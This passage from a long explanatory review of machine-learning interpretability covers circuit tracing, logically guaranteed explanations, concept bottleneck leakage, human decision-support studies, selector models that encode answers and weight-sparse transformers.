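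| Influence that passes through named groups of features | two prompts about capitals | 53% |
| Prompts for which the graph gave "satisfying insight" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

The first figure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Easier prompts would presumably have raised the score. The second comes from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training transcoders, and the third from *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on that method. The last figure is Lindsey and colleagues' judgment of their own attempts. They describe their published examples, which are successes, as a biased sample.

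The 80% and 53% are shares of influence within the corrected replacement model. A graph could score 100% and still have wrong labels.

Simplifying the graphs so that people can read them reduces the share further. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' standard pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behavior explained, but it often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group the nodes by hand to get a diagram as simple as the one for Dallas. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one word to another, only what it moved.

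The method has spread since 2025. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for it and said the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1. With all 32 targeted layers replaced and no corrections, the generator produced qualitatively the same images, though not identical. The attention layers were left unchanged, so here too the replacement covers only part of the network.

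### Explanations with a guarantee

By contrast, logical methods explain less but with certainty. An abductive explanation is a set of features X such that every possible input that agrees with the given one on X gets the same output, and no proper subset of X has this property. In the two-feature example, the only such set is {x₁}. No experiment can contradict this explanation, because it covers all four possible inputs.

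For a neural network, a logic solver has to prove that no input in the region gets a different answer. This is hard because each neuron can be on or off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by fixing some neurons in the state they have for the given input. Suppose a neuron is on when 2x₁ + x₃ > 0, and the input is (1, 1, 3). The sum is 5, so the solver treats the neuron as on and adds "2x₁ + x₃ > 0" to the explanation as a condition. The guarantee still holds for the original network on all inputs that meet the condition.

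On networks that predict heart-attack risk from 13 measurements, an earlier method never finished if there were more than four layers, while the new one explained much deeper networks, with a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation. But the main experiments used at most 14 layers of 50 neurons, or 700 in total, and more methods ran out of time with 200 neurons per layer, so current language models are far too large for these methods.

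The explanations can also be hard to read. Some are formulas that take up megabytes, although other software can turn them into pictures that show, for example, how far each pixel in an image of a digit could darken without changing the answer. A guarantee about inputs and outputs also doesn't reveal the steps in between. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways have the same abductive explanations.

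### Post-hoc explanation or built-in trace?

Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on existing models and leave their accuracy unchanged. In the 2020 audit by Subramanian and colleagues, the module network with the most accurate steps was 3 points less accurate than the same underlying model without modules. A bank or hospital that already uses a fixed network can compute SHAP scores right away, but would need a new model to get a built-in trace.

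The steps in a built-in trace are part of the model's computation, so an experimenter can intervene on them directly. In circuit tracing, the steps belong to a replacement model, so the experimenter must first show that the original model does something similar. Both methods can mislabel a step, but researchers label a circuit's features after seeing what they respond to, whereas designers name modules after what they hope the modules will do, before there is any evidence.

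The two approaches also work together. Johnson and colleagues used gradients to find out what their modules responded to, and researchers could use SHAP or a sparse autoencoder inside a *find* module for the same purpose.

No published study seems to have compared a module network's trace with a post-hoc explanation of the same answers. In the closest study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested attention maps and Grad-CAM on one model and found that neither helped. Their numbers can't be compared with those from the Stack-NMN study because the models, questions and amounts of practice all differed.

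The missing experiment would be fairly simple. One group would see a module network's trace, a second would see a Grad-CAM map for the same answers, and a third would see only the picture and the question. All three would get feedback during practice and then predict the network's failures on new pictures. The third group is essential because feedback alone improved predictions by 13 percentage points in 2018.

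## Other models built to be interpretable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as who gets parole, people should use models that are interpretable in the first place rather than rely on post-hoc explanations. The argument supports designs with readable parts in general, although her best example is far simpler than a module network.

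### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, it would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people are affected.

Two models can agree closely without using the same information. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool, to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't.

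COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). According to Rudin, a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, and a judge could check it by hand.

The usual objection is that interpretable models are less accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argued that allowing only such models is often a severe limitation, whereas a method like LIME works with any model. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) defines a way to calculate how much accuracy a model gives up to be interpretable. Rudin says it is a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability, at least for data with meaningful columns. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical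 grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Rudin's strongest evidence comes from tabular data and she accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images. The more important problem for module networks is that a module may not compute what its name suggests. Rudin writes that interpretable models supply explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes". This is true of the three rules, partly because "age" is already a column in the data. But a network that has to learn what "bone spur" means from pixels could learn to detect something else.

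### How a concept score can carry the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to predict named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

For a knee X-ray x, the concepts c include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and y is the severity of arthritis. If a doctor sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept and get a new prediction. Every input passes through the same two stages, so the architecture isn't input-adaptive, but the list of concepts serves the same purpose as a trace.

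The two parts can be trained in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g is trained first, and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once, so errors in the answer can also change the concepts g learns.

The concepts usually reach f as scores instead of yes-or-no values, which allows leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always no. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so the model should have done no better than guessing.

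The scores still differ from digit to digit, because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. Suppose the network produces these (invented) scores:

| Digit | "Is a 4" | "Is a 5" | Rounded | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | no, no | yes |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | no, no | yes |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | no, no | no |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | no, no | no |

The rule "odd if either score is above 0.05" gets all four right. Someone who reads the trace sees "not a 4, not a 5" beside a correct answer and learns nothing about how the model reached it. In the real experiment, accuracy was 69%. The concept network leaked information about the odd-or-even labels even though Mahinpei and colleagues had used sequential training, in which it never saw those labels.

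Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the information that the soft scores ĉ add about the answer once the hard concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty measured in bits. In the table, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is odd and the scores leave none, so the leakage is one bit. An accuracy of 69% on a balanced yes-or-no question implies at least about 0.1 bits of leakage.

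Leakage gets worse when a needed concept is missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only the first two. When those two concepts disagree, the answer depends on the third number. The best possible AUC (the chance that a random "yes" case scores above a random "no" case) using only the two concepts is 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third number.

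Rounding the scores to yes or no blocks most of the information that passes this way. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with soft scores was highly accurate on artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. Rounding the scores lowered its accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about the input.

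Some later designs give each concept a whole vector instead of one score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that this tends to increase leakage, and the measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) agree, although they come from a single training run. *Measuring What Matters* measures leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. Leakage was 0.052 for the standard design, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.108 for a probabilistic version. A fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that the concepts explain the answer.

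### What it costs to stop the leak

Koh and colleagues compared the training methods on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color:

| Model | Wrong species |
|---|---|
| Standard network without concepts | 17.5% |
| Joint training | 19.9% |
| Sequential training | 24.3% |
| Independent training | 24.0% |

Independent training leaks least, because f learns only from true yes-or-no values and so can't learn what else the scores contain. (The concepts aren't strictly hard, since f still receives scores in use.) Independent training had an error rate 4 percentage points higher than joint training. On the knee X-rays, by contrast, the jointly and sequentially trained models were slightly more accurate than the standard network.

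The loss of accuracy can be much larger if the list of concepts is incomplete. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) reduced the bird concepts to 22. Independent training then gave 47.6% accuracy, while a model with 500 extra unlabelled values alongside the concepts reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign and that real applications need it, because nobody can list every relevant concept in advance.

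With leakage of this kind, the extra values must supply what the concepts miss, and the information about each concept must stay where a user can change it. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. Correcting concepts then improved the leaky model's answers. The leaky model also weighted the concepts much as the independently trained model did. On average, the two shared 4.3 of their five most important values for each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

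This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its concepts properly. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's answer, because the other 500 values, which have no names, also affect it. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. That seems to confuse explaining a prediction with making a correct one. A leak-free model with 22 concepts will often misidentify the bird, but those concepts still fully account for its prediction.

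### Do people catch more mistakes?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottlenecks on 705 people. One group of participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another sorted photographs of two sparrow species. The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, and nobody learned whether their own answers were correct. These were the shares of correct answers:

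| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer, and adding concepts made no significant difference overall. On the email task, however, concepts did help when the model was wrong, which is when help matters most. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

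Being able to change the concepts helped some people with the sparrows. They mostly changed concepts that were wrong, altering 33% of those and 5% of the correct ones. But in both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Leaving those people out, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly above the 79% for people shown the answer alone. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, although leaving out those who didn't use it made no such difference on emails.

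Clear models can also make people worse at catching mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues separated two properties that people often assume make a model interpretable, having few features and having visible internals. In experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its output, but the predictions were the same. People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a clear model were also less able to correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

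Here people got better at forward prediction but worse at catching errors, so success at forward prediction shouldn't be taken as evidence that people can catch errors. This doesn't contradict the email result, because a person can check the concept "time pressure" against the email but can't check the weight on the number of bathrooms by looking at an apartment. A module's output is more like the concept in this respect if it is a box or a map rather than a vector of 64 numbers.

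In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people work through models that researchers usually consider interpretable. The participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations grew. People would probably also make more mistakes when following longer layouts.

### When the selection gives away the answer

Some models explain each decision by selecting a few parts of the input. A selector receives the whole input and passes the selected parts to a predictor, which produces the answer. The explanation seems faithful by construction because the predictor receives nothing else.

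Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs, and corner pixels A and B are black in every picture. The selector classifies the full picture, then reveals pixel A for a cat and pixel B for a dog. The predictor learns that A means cat and B means dog. It is always right, but the "explanation" for each answer is a black pixel that looks the same in both kinds of picture.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that L2X, a method that trains the selector and predictor together, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. Choosing one pixel out of 784 can convey up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes 3.3, so the selector can reveal the digit through its choice of pixel. They also proved that if the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting at most one feature best satisfies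 a training objective that rewards accuracy and penalizes the number of features selected.

To detect the trick, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs with randomly hidden features. Random choices say nothing about the answer, so EVAL-X has to learn from the pixels themselves. They then gave it the pixels that each selector had chosen:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
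|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The predictor in their own method, REAL-X, also learns from random selections. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08 out of 4.

A selector can also omit the feature that determined its selection. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain, for whom a blood test for troponin determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. The selector uses the troponin value to choose which scan to pass to the predictor. The predictor can infer from the type of scan which case applies, so the troponin value never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient. In artificial data with a deciding feature of this kind, L2X selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of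 cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

### Could a layout do the same?

A controller that sees the whole input could do the same. This is an inference from Jethani and colleagues' result, since they studied selectors, not controllers. They come closest when they warn that a network that generates a small linear model for each input could hide the answer in that model's parameters.

For the question "Is there a red cube?", a controller with access to the picture might choose exist(filter[red](find[cube])) when the picture contains a red cube and exist(find[cube]) otherwise. If the modules are trained together on final answers, *filter* can learn to output a fixed pattern, and *exist* can learn to output "yes" whenever it receives that pattern. Every answer would be correct and both layouts would be readable, even though no module detects cubes.

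Changing *filter*'s output would change the answer, so the trace would even pass a simple intervention test. Swapping layouts would reveal the problem, because these modules would output "yes" for a picture without a red cube if it got the longer layout. Modules that performed their intended functions would still output "no".

How much information a controller could pass to the modules depends on its input. The N2NMN controller receives only the question, and GPT-3 writes VisProg's programs without the picture, so neither can encode what the picture shows. Both could still pass on a guess based on the question, such as "brown" when the question asks for a bear's color. The MANAS controller receives the shopper's history but not the candidate products, and its choice among 9,216 layouts could pass the modules up to 13 bits of information about that history.

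Routes in mixture-of-experts models can carry far more information. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recorded only which experts gpt-oss-20b used for each token. With 4 of 32 experts used in each of 24 layers, a token's route can carry at most 363 bits. From the observed selections, they estimated an upper limit of 206 bits. A decoder trained on these records recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages, so the routes contain nearly the whole text. Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test whether the model uses routes to pass along answers. Routes are less necessary for that purpose here, because each expert also receives the token's vector.

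The troponin problem applies even to a faithful controller, because a layout doesn't show what in the input led the controller to choose it. If that choice largely determines the answer, the trace leaves out an important part of the explanation.

### Networks with almost all the weights removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, using neither controllers nor named modules. They forced almost all of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to follow.

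They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it, "deleting" everything else by fixing it at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model did depend on it.

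The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A harder test of understanding is to use a circuit to predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Suppose its cutoff is 0.25. Two open brackets in 6 tokens give an average of 0.33, which is above the cutoff, so the model correctly closes two. In a list of 20 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.10, so the model should wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, and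 both the full model and dense models of similar ability failed as expected. These were forward predictions, but they came from researchers who had spent about a day on each circuit.

They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple. In other circuits, concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked at single weights instead of circuits for chosen tasks. It found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

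The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues still think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

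They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal values. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change through the bridges to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test, on colons in Python code, had a weaker effect. The sparse model here is a post-hoc explanation of the dense one, so, as with the replacement models in circuit tracing, researchers need evidence that the original works the same way.
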